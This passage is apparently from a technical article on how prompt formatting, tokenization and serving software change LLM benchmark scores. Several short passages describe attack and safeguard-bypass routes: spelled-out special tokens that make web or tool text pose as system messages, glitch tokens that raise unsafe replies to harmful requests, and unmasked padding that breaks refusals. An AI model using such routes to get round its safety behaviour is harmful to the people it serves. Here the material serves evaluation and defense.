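The scores measure how much the model's text overlaps with a reference answer. Llama's score fell by a sizable 29 percent with tabs. The test covered a single task, with ten questions and five versions of the prompt. Those 50 runs could easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of robustness.

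The two studies also differ in that Jeoung and colleagues separated the instruction, the examples and the question, while Su and colleagues separated the examples from one another. Overlap scores give partial credit, so a slightly different sentence lowers the score only a little, but a multiple-choice score can change completely when two letters have nearly equal probabilities.

The choice of separator may also matter. Whitespace and rows of "#" signs commonly divide documents, while a "?" between two examples is odd and could look like part of the text. This can't be the full explanation, because accuracy can differ widely even between two common separators. On Banking77, a task that sorts customers' questions into categories, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied between about 20 and 80 percent depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

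The studies show that separators can have large effects in some formats, but they don't establish a typical effect size. An experimenter can't assume that a given benchmark is unaffected by the choice of separator. Indices of format sensitivity exist because a single comparison gives so little information about it.

### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Developers often build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text can get its own token but almost never appear in the model's training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username in GPT-2's vocabulary. Byte pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces of every merge, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username " TheNitromeFan" and the fragment " TheNitrome", which the tokenizer produces only when "Fan" doesn't follow.

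If a token never appears in the training text, the network never learns a useful embedding for it. Land and Bartolo searched for such tokens by looking for embeddings that were close to zero or similar to those of tokens known to be unused. They tested the most suspicious 2 percent with prompts whose obvious continuation was to repeat the token, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent. Typically, 0.1 to 1 percent of a model's vocabulary failed this test. In Llama 3 8B, 556 tokens failed.

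A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's can leave more tokens under-trained. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7 7B, which used the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 178.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (October 2026) reported much higher failure rates in *GlitchPatch*. They asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one of these tasks for 11.9 percent of its tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B for 17.2 percent. The rates for repetition alone were 6.8 and 9.1 percent. These figures don't show that the problem has grown, because the test is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. It covers the whole vocabulary and requires an exact copy, and a token can fail it without being rare in training.

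The failures can still affect ordinary questions. When a prompt mentioned "fortawesome", which is a single token, a model described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when the prompt had "fort awesome" instead. A benchmark that contains usernames, product names or code identifiers may partly measure whether the model ever learned those tokens.

Line endings are a less obvious source of rare tokens. Files saved on Windows usually end each line with a carriage return and a line break. Land and Bartolo found that the carriage return was untrained in GPT-2, and that punctuation followed by a carriage return was the main source of under-trained tokens in Mistral's models. Converting all line endings to plain line breaks before the experiment avoids these tokens.

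### The same text split in an unusual way

A tokenizer normally produces one of the many token sequences that can spell a text. Other sequences arise when software cuts a prompt in the middle of a word, or tokenizes two pieces of text separately and joins the results. The separate space after "Answer:" is a mild case. The characters stay the same, but the network receives a token sequence that was rare or absent in its training data.

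Tang and colleagues removed merges from two tokenizers to stop them from producing tokens that the models handled badly. In Qwen3.8-27B, one of these tokens was "rastructure". The tokenizer also builds "Infrastructure" from this piece, so after the removal it split that word into three tokens instead of one, and the model failed tests on a word it had previously handled correctly. Overall, 6.5 percent of Qwen's previously normal tokens and 9.7 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's began to fail. These percentages include the many tokens whose encoding didn't change, so the failure rate among tokens whose encoding did change must be higher.

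An unusual split can also help. The same change repaired 37 percent of Llama's problem tokens and 41 percent of Qwen's. Tang and colleagues then searched for the best split for each problem token, leaving all other tokens unchanged. This repaired an average of 85 percent of problem tokens across ten models.

They also inserted problem tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and a judge model rated 23.4 percent of the replies unsafe. After they replaced those tokens with better splits of the same characters, the rate fell to 6.1 percent. The requests had the same wording in both conditions, so printing their full text in a paper would not explain the difference.

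### Text that changes when software tokenizes it again

In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the model's replies and another computes the updates to its weights. If the first program passes on text instead of token IDs, the second must tokenize it again and may get different tokens from the ones the model produced. This can happen because the model can choose any token at each step, so it may split text differently from the tokenizer.

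Suppose a model writes a space with a probability of 0.02 and then "D" with a probability of 0.9, for a combined probability of 0.018. The tokenizer then turns the text into the single token " D", to which the model had given a probability of 0.6. The training program records 0.6 instead of 0.018 and adjusts the probability of a token the model never chose. Many training methods divide each token's new probability by its old one to limit the size of an update, and this ratio means little if the generation and training programs use different tokens.

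Agents face this problem at every turn. After a tool call, the software typically reads the call as structured data, writes it back as text, applies the chat template again and tokenizes the whole conversation. Reading and rewriting the call can change spaces or the order of fields, and tokenizing again can split the same text into different tokens. When any of this happens, the model continues from a history that differs from the one it acted on. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a different split alone can sometimes change behavior, although they tested short tasks, not agents.

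The remedy is to save the token IDs the model generated and append only the new tokens for the tool's result. Laguna's developers compare the old and new text after each generation step, which catches changed characters. If the same text has been split into different tokens, only comparing the token IDs can reveal the change.

### Special tokens spelled out in a dataset

Ordinary text can produce special tokens, although it isn't supposed to, when software renders the whole conversation as text before tokenizing it. The tokenizer then converts every string that spells a special token, whether it came from the template or the dataset. The same conversion occurs when a prompt ends up with two BOS tokens.

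Suppose a benchmark question quotes a programming guide that contains the text of Llama 3.1's end-of-turn token. The tokenizer converts that text to the ID 128009, which ends the user's turn in the middle of the question. The rest of the question follows without a role marker. If the quoted text also spells out an assistant header, the model receives the words after the header as its own earlier reply. An attacker can use the same method to make text in a web page or tool result look like a system message.

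Tokenizers can also turn ordinary text in training data into special tokens. Land and Bartolo expected certain special tokens, such as one that marks a hidden word, to be completely untrained, but often found signs that the models had seen them. They suspect that the training data included code and guides about language models that spell out these tokens. The tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for code, has no entry for the byte 0xF1 and replaces it with the end-of-text token.

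Turning off the setting that makes the tokenizer add a BOS token doesn't stop it from converting the spelling of a special token in a message into the token itself. Many tokenizers have a separate option to treat these spellings as ordinary characters. The safest approach is to tokenize each message's content with that option on and insert the template's own markers directly as token IDs. Breaking up the spelling with an extra character also works, but it changes the question.

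Counting end-of-turn tokens can find affected prompts. The Llama 3.1 prompt about the capital of France contains two, one after the system block and one after the question. Any other prompt with one system message and one user message should also contain exactly two. If it has three, one of them came from the data.

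## How serving software changes the token sequence for the same weights

An experimenter who carefully chooses the template, roles and spacing may still not control what the model receives, because a serving engine or hosting company renders the final prompt. The serving software also parses the model's reply and determines what gets recorded. In one test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, the company's official service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the first run of the released weights on vLLM produced 218.

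### The path of a request

The serving engine first checks whether it supports everything in a request, such as tool definitions. It then converts the messages to its own internal format, a step called normalization, and passes them to the chat template and the tokenizer. It may group several prompts into a batch. After the model generates a reply, a parser separates the visible answer from any reasoning and tool calls. The evaluation harness stores and scores what the parser returns.

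| Step | Example of an error | What the error changes |
|---|---|---|
| Request check | the engine refuses the request or ignores a setting | the input, or whether the model runs at all |
| Normalization | an empty message becomes a list | the input |
| Template | the generation prompt is missing | the input |
| Tokenizer | a second BOS token appears | the input |
| Batching | padding enters the computation | the computation |
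| Token selection | the engine applies a penalty nobody asked for | the reply |
| Parser | a tool call in an unexpected format disappears | the recorded answer |
| Harness | an error message counts as the model's reply | the recorded answer |

As before, x, T and k are the messages, template and tokenizer. Let N be the normalization and g the parser and harness together, so that the recorded result is r = g(y) for a reply y. Then

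p(r | x) = Σ p(y | k(T(N(x)))),

where the sum covers every reply y for which g(y) = r. An error in N, T or k changes what the model writes. An error in g only changes the record, and the model may have answered correctly. In a conversation with several turns the two kinds mix, because the recorded reply becomes part of the next x.

When serving software rejects a request, the model can appear to lack the ability being tested. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same tool request to four engines. Ollama rejected it for Phi-3 and Gemma 3 before either model ran, and the harness stored a generic error message as the assistant's reply. A simple analysis of the saved conversations would give both models a score of 0 percent. llama.cpp ran the same weights and returned a reply. With its default settings, vLLM refused the request regardless of the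 model, while SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as plain text.

When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt text instead, every reply from Gemma 3 4B was a valid call. But Llama 3.2 3B made valid calls in only 44 percent of its replies with the text description alone, compared with 82 percent when it also received the native definitions. These figures are rough because they come from eight runs per model.

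### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the loss of Kimi K2's tool calls to its causes. The test sends 4,000 requests and checks each tool call against the definitions in the request.

| Software | Tool calls attempted | Invalid | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's official service | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

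The post's text gives different figures for the repaired version, 971 valid calls and 316 invalid. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs, because the table's numbers add up and match its stated accuracy of 76 percent, while the text's "4.4x improvement" matches the 971 valid calls. In both sets, the repaired version made about three quarters as many valid calls as the official service.

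Most of the original failures came from a missing generation prompt. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template function only the settings that the function lists by name. Kimi's function didn't list the setting that adds the generation prompt and accepted it only through a catch-all for unnamed extras, so vLLM dropped it without raising an error. The rendered prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting an assistant turn. Rendering the prompt outside vLLM and sending it to an interface that applies no template revealed the problem and removed most of the failures. Moonshot then added the setting to the function's list.

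Another error affected past assistant messages that contained a tool call but no text. vLLM's normalization turned the empty text into a list with one empty item. Kimi's template was written to handle plain text, so it inserted the list's code representation, `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, into the conversation as if the assistant had said it. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

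The last cause involved vLLM's strict parser. Kimi K2 labels its tool calls with IDs such as "functions.search:2", and the parser looked for the tool's name after the period. Some conversations contained IDs from other systems, such as "search:0", and the model sometimes copied their format. When an ID had no period, the parser failed and discarded the call, even if the tool and its arguments were right. Moonshot's official service renames old IDs before the model receives them, so the model has no other format to copy.

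A more tolerant parser could recover the discarded calls from the saved raw text, but it couldn't undo the effects of the missing generation prompt or the stray list, which had already changed what the model wrote. The counts in the table can't show exactly how much of the loss came from parsing and how much from input errors, because an engine may record a discarded call as an ordinary text reply. The author's test with an externally rendered prompt is better evidence that input errors caused most of the loss.

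After the fixes, the model on vLLM still sometimes called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the current request. Moonshot's service produced zero invalid calls, but it has a component called the Enforcer that prevents the model from generating calls to undeclared tools. The weights alone might not achieve the same result.

Moonshot's official service also gives the model a different prompt than the published template does. In *Token count differences between hf transformers and Moonshot AI API*, a user found that the same request took 391 tokens with the template and 335 on the service. Moonshot replied that its service describes tools in a more compact format, which was too complex to put in the template. An engine that follows the published template exactly may therefore not reproduce the official input.

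Errors in the template itself can hurt performance just as much. An early K2 template left out all previous tool calls. *Update tokenizer_config.json* reports that fixing this raised the score on Tau²'s airline tasks from 14 to 50 percent.

### Kimi K3 and its missing template

Most engines read chat templates written in a small language called Jinja. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026, it put the formatting rules in a Python file instead of a Jinja template. DeepSeek-V3.2 had shipped the same way, according to *miss chat template file?*. Software that can't run the Python file needs a replacement, and Unsloth published one within hours of K3's release.

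A developer of ChatLint, a program that tests chat templates, compared this replacement with Moonshot's code and posted the results on Unsloth's Hugging Face page. The developer rendered the same conversations with both and counted the outputs that were identical byte for byte. None of the 1,176 conversations with tools matched, and 419 of the 824 without tools did. For ChatLint's own test conversations, 134 of 296 renderings matched.

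All the conversations with tools failed because the replacement ordered and spaced the fields of the tool definitions differently. A program that reads the data would ignore these differences, but they change the tokens the model receives in every request with tools. The comparison didn't run the model, so it can't show whether this affects the model's answers.

Another error changes the meaning of the conversation by mislabeling tool results that arrive out of order, as they often do when software runs several tools at once. If the model requests the weather in Zurich and then the current time, the time may arrive first. Moonshot's code sorts the results into the order of the requests. Unsloth's template assigned the labels in that order without sorting the results, so the model received "14:00" labeled as the weather.

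The ChatLint developer also wrote a new template and proposed it on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. It matched the original code on all 24,000 randomly generated conversations and on 292 of the 296 test renderings. The known exception occurs when tool arguments arrive as JSON text, as OpenAI's API returns them, because a Jinja template can't parse JSON. Another developer then found that the template crashed in llama.cpp, where one of its variables had the same name as a built-in function. After the ChatLint developer renamed the variable, all 28 of the other developer's reference tests passed.

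The figures for Unsloth's template apply to one early revision. In August 2026, vLLM's documentation still said that K3 ships without a Jinja template. For K3, vLLM runs Moonshot's own code, which tokenizes structural markers separately from users' text, so a marker quoted in a message can't become a special token.

Moonshot's released code skips messages with the role "developer", which OpenAI now prefers to "system" in its API, and raises no error, so an experimenter's instructions may never reach the model. bibibi12345 noted in *Partial Mode Support* that Moonshot's service can continue a reply the user has started, whereas the released code treats that text as a finished message and opens a new assistant turn. If an experimenter writes the first words of the model's answer, the model would therefore receive different input from the service than from the released code.

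### Padding and masking

Prompts in a batch usually differ in length, but the network processes them as rows of equal length. Software often fills the shorter rows with pad tokens, which go on the left so that each prompt still ends where the reply begins. A mask then excludes these tokens from attention. With m_j equal to 0 for a pad token and 1 for a real one, the attention weights are

A_ij = m_j exp(s_ij) / [m₁ exp(s_i1) + m₂ exp(s_i2) + … + m_i exp(s_ii)].

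If the software omits the mask, every m_j is 1 and the pads count as real input. Suppose the exponentials for the real tokens add up to 10 and each pad contributes 1. Eight pads then receive 8/18, or 44 percent, of the attention, and 128 pads receive 93 percent. The amount of padding depends on the longest prompt in the batch, so a model's answer to one question could depend on which other questions are in the batch.

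Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, deliberately left padding unmasked in ten post-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and put up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt. On 128 TruthfulQA questions, text quality dropped sharply with four or more pads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Qwen 1.8B. In one example, Llama 2 7B answered "Are you a human?" normally with four pads, returned nothing with eight and produced gibberish with 16. The Gemma models kept high scores at every padding length.

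Padding's effect on social bias was less regular. In Llama 3.1 8B, age bias fell as padding increased, while physical appearance bias in ambiguous questions rose until 16 pads and then fell. One question asked whether a grandfather or a grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, although the text didn't say. With 1, 2 or 128 pads, the model correctly answered that this couldn't be determined, but with 0, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 it chose one of the two people.

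To test safety, Himelstein and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 8B 200 harmful requests with different numbers of padding tokens. The model mostly refused when there were fewer than 32 padding tokens, but with 128 it gave harmful answers to 77.5 percent of the requests. A safety test with this padding error could therefore report a severe weakness that the model doesn't have in normal use. The study simulates the error and doesn't estimate how often real systems make it.

 

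Padding can cause problems even when it is masked correctly. *Bug Report*, by atbolsh, describes a fault in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from 2026. The test added 13 different amounts of padding to a 282-token prompt that included one image, using a correct mask. Twelve of these amounts changed the model's next-token scores by at most about 0.7. With seven pads, the largest change was 40, and the top choice switched from an ordinary word to a special token for audio. The model then wrote a bare caption instead of answering in a sentence, which a reader could mistake for random variation.

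atbolsh later found that the fault occurs only when the padded length is one more than a multiple of 32, as 289 is. If lengths are evenly spread, that would affect about one padded image prompt in 32. Text-only prompts were fine at every length tried. A Google representative reproduced the fault and passed it to an internal team.

### Separating tokens, sampling and rounding

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They applied the chat template outside the engines, sent one prompt at a time and requested the most likely token at each step. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For three gaps on GSM8K, the table shows how many percentage points they recovered by changing one setting.

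| Model and engine | Gap to the reference | Gain from removing the engine's BOS token | Gain from turning off the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 9.9 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B, Ollama | 16.6 | 7.4 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B, LMDeploy | 4.9 | 4.7 | not tested |

Ollama added a BOS token even in a mode meant to pass the prompt through unchanged. Llama 3.1's template already includes one, so the model received two. Removing the duplicate raised the model's score on a benchmark by more than eight points, although Peng and colleagues found that a second BOS token increased this model's perplexity by only about 2 percent.

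The repetition penalty is a sampling setting that lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which may hurt a math solution that has to repeat numbers. For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the two gains add up to more than the gap, so their effects aren't independent.

Replies can still differ when the tokens and sampling settings match. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In 16-bit arithmetic, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because 2049 has no exact representation and rounds down, but 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Engines add numbers in different orders to save time, and the order can also depend on the batch size. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first and therefore the rest of the reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan,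 Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the system configuration is enough to make benchmark results hard to reproduce.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) changed only the code that computes attention inside vLLM. About 55 percent of Qwen3-8B's replies to math problems changed, compared with 0.9 percent when the same code ran twice. Accuracy rose only from 90.2 to 92.6 percent, or six questions out of 256. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the batch size altered at least one token in 3.7 percent of comparisons with 16-bit arithmetic and in none with 32-bit.

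Pape and colleagues found no numerical setting that consistently raised or lowered scores. Turning off one form of caching raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA by 3.5 points with Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points with llama.cpp. GPQA has 198 questions, so the first change is seven questions and the second is one. The tokens and sampling settings are therefore the first things to check when there are large gaps in one direction. Rounding can plausibly explain cases where many replies change but the average score changes little.

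### The same model from different providers

Many companies host open-weight models using software their customers can't inspect. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, with 32 runs per provider at high reasoning effort. The median score was 93.3 percent for several providers, but 83.3 for Amazon, 80.0 for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 for CompactifAI.

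Azure's gap came from the prompt, because its older version of vLLM ignored the reasoning setting and ran every request at medium. OpenAI's own score at medium is also 80.0 percent, and Azure's score rose to 93.3 percent after the fix. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of models, so its result probably reflects altered weights. Willison found no explanation for Amazon's score.

Results can also vary within a single provider. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times each at temperature 0, through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to different providers. Depending on the model, 26 to 92 percent of sentences received the same label every time. For five of the models, most of the variance arose within providers. The same task was perfectly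 reproducible on the researchers' own hardware. The variation within a provider could come from changes in batching or from servers running different software.

Outsiders can detect some changed prompts by checking token counts. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the input token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the counts under each model's official template. The counts differed for 44 percent of endpoints. Nine endpoints consistently reported between one and 25 extra tokens, which the researchers interpret as hidden prompts.

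Some of these additions may be harmless. The researchers left Llama's automatic date block out of their own count because providers may omit it. The endpoint with 25 extra tokens served Llama 3.2 3B, and the default system block in the Llama 3.1 prompt about the capital of France is also exactly 25 tokens long, so that provider may have used the official template. A single extra token on a Llama endpoint could be a second BOS token. Prompts with equal token counts can still differ, for example when one date replaces another of the same length.

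### Tests that developers publish

Moonshot created the K2 Vendor Verifier because, as it wrote in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Kimi K2's performance was inconsistent across providers. The test compares a provider's decisions about when to call a tool with those of the official service. Precision is the share of the provider's calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official calls that the provider made. The similarity score combines them:

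F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The repaired vLLM run had a precision of 82.0 percent and a recall of 85.2 percent, for an F1 of 83.6 percent. Even a correct provider won't reach 100 percent, because the models sample their replies, which can vary each time. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* gives an acceptance threshold of about 73 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, so a small input error could go unnoticed.

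Moonshot released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Parameter check | wrong temperature or other sampling settings |
| OCRBench | basic failures with images, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | errors in preparing images |
| AIME 2025 | caching errors and low-precision weights that show up in long replies |
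| Tool-call test | wrong decisions to call a tool, or invalid calls |
| SWE-bench | failures in complete coding tasks |

The parameter check comes first because many of the poor scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. OpenAI also publishes a compatibility test for gpt-oss, which checks features such as tool calling.

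*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, which runs a provider's output through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token is from the one the copy would produce. When both sides use the same random seed, more than 98 percent of tokens match despite rounding differences. The test can detect within 300 tokens that weights have been compressed to four bits. However, the trusted copy needs the same rendered prompt as the provider, because a different template may make the tokens diverge even when the weights are identical.

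Tests that compare samples of text can also mistake a changed prompt for a different model. Wang and colleagues added a system message containing one space to five models without changing their weights. An established test, Model Equality Testing, wrongly reported a different model in three cases. For Qwen2.5, the added message also removes the template's default sentence about the model's identity, so the prompt changed by more than a space. Their own test, which compares the tools a model chooses, made no errors with this message and one error with a longer system prompt. It is therefore better at identifying the weights, but it could miss a prompt change that affects a benchmark score.

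## Testing for these effects and reporting them

Before choosing a template, a researcher has to decide whether the score should estimate how a model behaves in a particular product, how well it can perform under the best conditions, or how it behaves on average across reasonable prompts. These goals call for different templates, and the choice can change which of two models scores higher.

### What a score can estimate

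Let A(m, T) be the accuracy of model m under template T.

- Behavior as deployed is A(m, T_d), where T_d is the template the product uses. The researcher copies that template, including any date and default text, even if another one would score higher.
- Best achievable performance is the highest A(m, T) among the templates the researcher tries. This requires a separate search for each model.
- Average behavior is Σ w_T A(m, T), where the weights w_T add up to one. The researcher has to choose the templates and their weights before seeing any results.

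A company that wants to know how often its chatbot refuses requests should test it with the template used in deployment. Researchers testing whether a model could help with a dangerous task should look for the template that makes the model perform best, because a poor one could hide an ability. A general claim, such as that a model corrects its own mistakes, needs evidence from more than one template.

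Ten governments and other public bodies jointly published *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for independent evaluators. It recommends always scoring different models' answers the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary with the goal. Results from a prompt that works badly for a model give little information about what the model could do with a better one.

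### Two models under two templates

Suppose a researcher tests two models with two templates. The scores below are hypothetical.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 61 | 62 |
| A minus B | +10 | −12 | −1 | +8 |

Testing with only template 1 would show model A ahead by 10 points, while testing with only template 2 would show model B ahead by 12. A paper reporting only one of these results would give readers no sign that the ranking depends on the template.

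The interaction measures how much the gap between the models changes:

(70 − 50) − (60 − 62) = 22 points.

If a template made every model 20 points worse, the interaction between template and model would be zero and the ranking would stay the same. A large interaction means the template affects the models differently, so a single score per model can't support a general ranking.

Even the average depends on how the templates are weighted. Model B leads by one point if both templates count equally, but model A leads if template 1 gets more than about 55 percent of the weight. A developer whose product always uses template 1 has no reason to count template 2.

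### One shared template or each model's own

A shared template usually puts at least one model outside its post-training format, so the comparison can be unfair even though all the models receive the same text. If template 1 is native to model A and template 2 is native to model B, A scores 70 and B scores 62 when each uses its native template. Giving both models template 2 would make A look worse than B.

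Native templates also have a drawback, because they can add different content to the prompt. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes an appendix with the wrappers for the two model families it tests. The Dream models receive the default system message "You are a helpful assistant", and the LLaDA models receive no system message. The base models also received chat markers, which readers would not expect from the word "base".

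For post-trained models, it is usually better to keep the experimenter's messages the same and render them with each model's native template. If the templates add optional text, such as a default system message, the researcher can also run a version with the same system message for every model. A shared plain-text format is more useful for base models, or as an extra condition to measure how much a result depends on the native format.

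Comparing a base model with its post-trained version requires scoring both models with and without the chat template, because each may do best in a different format.

### Uncertainty over questions and templates

Each template should receive the same questions, so that the researcher can compare answers question by question. Suppose a model answers 500 questions under two templates and scores 70 percent with one and 66 percent with the other. It answers 40 questions correctly only with the first template and 20 only with the second. With b = 40, c = 20 and n = 500, the standard error of the difference is

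√[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = 0.015, or 1.5 points.

Treating the two runs as unrelated samples gives a standard error of 2.9 points, which makes the 4-point difference only 1.4 standard errors. In the paired analysis, the same difference is 2.6 standard errors, because pairing removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others, which affects both templates equally.

More questions don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of template. If a claim covers a whole population of templates and the study samples K of them, the variance of the average score is roughly

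σ_T² / K + σ_Q² / n,

where σ_T is the spread of scores between templates and σ_Q is the spread between questions. Suppose accuracy is around 60 percent and scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points. One template and 1,000 questions give a standard error of 5.2 points. Using 10,000 questions only lowers it to 5.0, but using ten templates with the original 1,000 questions lowers it to 2.2.

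In the two-model example, the gap is +10 points under one template and −12 under the other. If the two templates are random draws from a larger set, the average gap is −1 point with a standard error of 11. Model B leads on average, but the data are almost no help in telling which model is better across the larger set. Templates that a researcher picks by hand aren't a random sample, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

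A statistical model can estimate these effects together. NIST, the US standards agency, applied generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These are regressions that estimate how difficult each question is along with how well each model performs. In many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. NIST's analysis concerns questions and models, but a researcher could extend it to templates:

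log[p / (1 − p)] = model + question + template + (model × template).

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. The last term is the interaction, which shows whether the template changes the ranking. Estimating it well takes more than two templates.

### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

A comparison between the native template and plain text shows that something in the template matters, but it doesn't show what. To find out, the researcher can start from the native token IDs and change one part in each condition. For the Llama 3.1 prompt about the capital of France, the conditions could look like this:

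| Condition | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Native prompt | 42 |
| BOS token removed | 41 |
| Second BOS token added | 43 |
| Different date of the same length | 42 |
| Knowledge cutoff and date removed | 22 |
| Generation prompt removed | 38 |
| Question with only a BOS token | 8 |

Changing the date tests whether its content matters, while removing both lines also shortens the prompt by 20 tokens. If scores change only when the lines are removed, the particular date is unlikely to be the cause.

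Editing the token IDs directly is safer than changing the text and tokenizing it again. Before the run, a short program can compare the original and edited lists of IDs and print every position where they differ, which a check for identical bytes can't do.

A single software option may also change more than one thing. Turning on the chat template in lm-evaluation-harness also removes the space that the program normally puts between the prompt and the answer. This is sensible after a generation prompt, but it changes the scored answer from " A" to "A". Someone who compares runs with the option on and off therefore can't attribute the whole difference to the role markers.

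Changing one part at a time can miss effects that occur only in combination. For example, a missing system message might matter only when the BOS token is missing too. If two changes look important, the researcher should test all four combinations of them.

### The Format Sensitivity Index

Several researchers have proposed a single number for how much a model's score depends on format. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, defines it as the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy on a task:

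FSI(m, t) = max A(m, t, f) − min A(m, t, f),

where m is the model, t is the task and f ranges over the prompt formats. A second index, the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI), does the same for the share of replies from which the scoring program can extract an answer. Mehta also divides FSI by the model's average accuracy to get a normalized version, nFSI.

Mehta tested four post-trained models on seven question-answering tasks of 200 questions each. Each model answered every question five times in each of five formats, for a total of 140,000 replies. The formats were the answer alone, JSON, labeled fields, labeled fields between delimiters, and reasoning followed by an answer. Mehta requested each format in ordinary text, so the results don't measure the effect of changing the chat template. The table shows averages over the seven tasks. For FSI and PSI, a value of 1 equals 100 percentage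 points.

| Model | FSI | 95% interval for FSI | PSI | nFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.607 to 0.872 | 0.969 | 2.370 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.554 | 0.418 to 0.655 | 0.743 | 0.926 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.221 | 0.088 to 0.379 | 0.284 | 0.601 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.024 | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.037 |

Phi-4's accuracy differed by an average of 76 points between its best and worst formats, while Qwen2.5 72B's differed by only 2. Qwen was by far the largest model, so the test can't separate the effect of size from differences in training.

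Most of the large gaps came from replies that the scoring program couldn't read. With the JSON format, Phi-4 started 85.3 percent of its replies with a code fence, a marker that sets off a block of code, although the prompt prohibited this kind of formatting. The program could extract an answer from only 2.8 percent of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7 percent. This failure matters to a developer whose software needs plain JSON, but it isn't evidence that JSON made Phi-4 worse at answering the questions.

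Mehta found a correlation of 0.825 between accuracy and the share of readable replies. The scoring produces part of this correlation, because an unreadable reply counts as wrong and so accuracy can never exceed the share of readable replies. To separate accuracy from readability, a researcher can also report accuracy among readable replies, or rescore the saved replies with a program that accepts more formats. The first option can mislead if a model tends to produce readable replies only on easy questions.

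The length limit probably added to the problem. Mehta allowed 24 tokens per reply, which left little room in the format where the model is told to reason before answering. A larger limit might have changed both the size of the gaps and which format did best.

Mehta also tried to keep prompt length constant by padding the prompts with whitespace. Token counts still differed by a median of 4.1 percent between formats, but restricting the analysis to groups that differed by at most 5 percent only changed the average FSI from 0.391 to 0.394. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the results. However, the padding adds whitespace tokens that ordinary prompts wouldn't contain, so it isn't a neutral control.

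FSI uses only the highest and lowest scores, so random error inflates it, and the inflation grows with the number of formats tested. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60 percent in every format, and each format gets its own sample of 200 questions. The expected FSI is about 4 points with two formats, 8 with five and 14 with 30, even though format has no effect. Using the same questions in every format, as Mehta did, reduces this error, but indices from studies with different numbers of formats still aren't directly comparable.

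The index also doesn't show which format produced which score. In the two-model example, model A has an FSI of 20 points and model B has an FSI of 2. Swapping B's two scores would leave both indices unchanged but reduce the interaction from 22 points to 18. Readers need the full table of scores to see whether a ranking changes, so FSI works best as a short summary next to it.

### Prompt format next to seeds and hardware

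A template effect can be hard to distinguish from other variation between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured several sources of variation on math benchmarks. It tested nine models with 20 random seeds each, where the seed determines which tokens are sampled, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The variation was worst on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 questions, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points.

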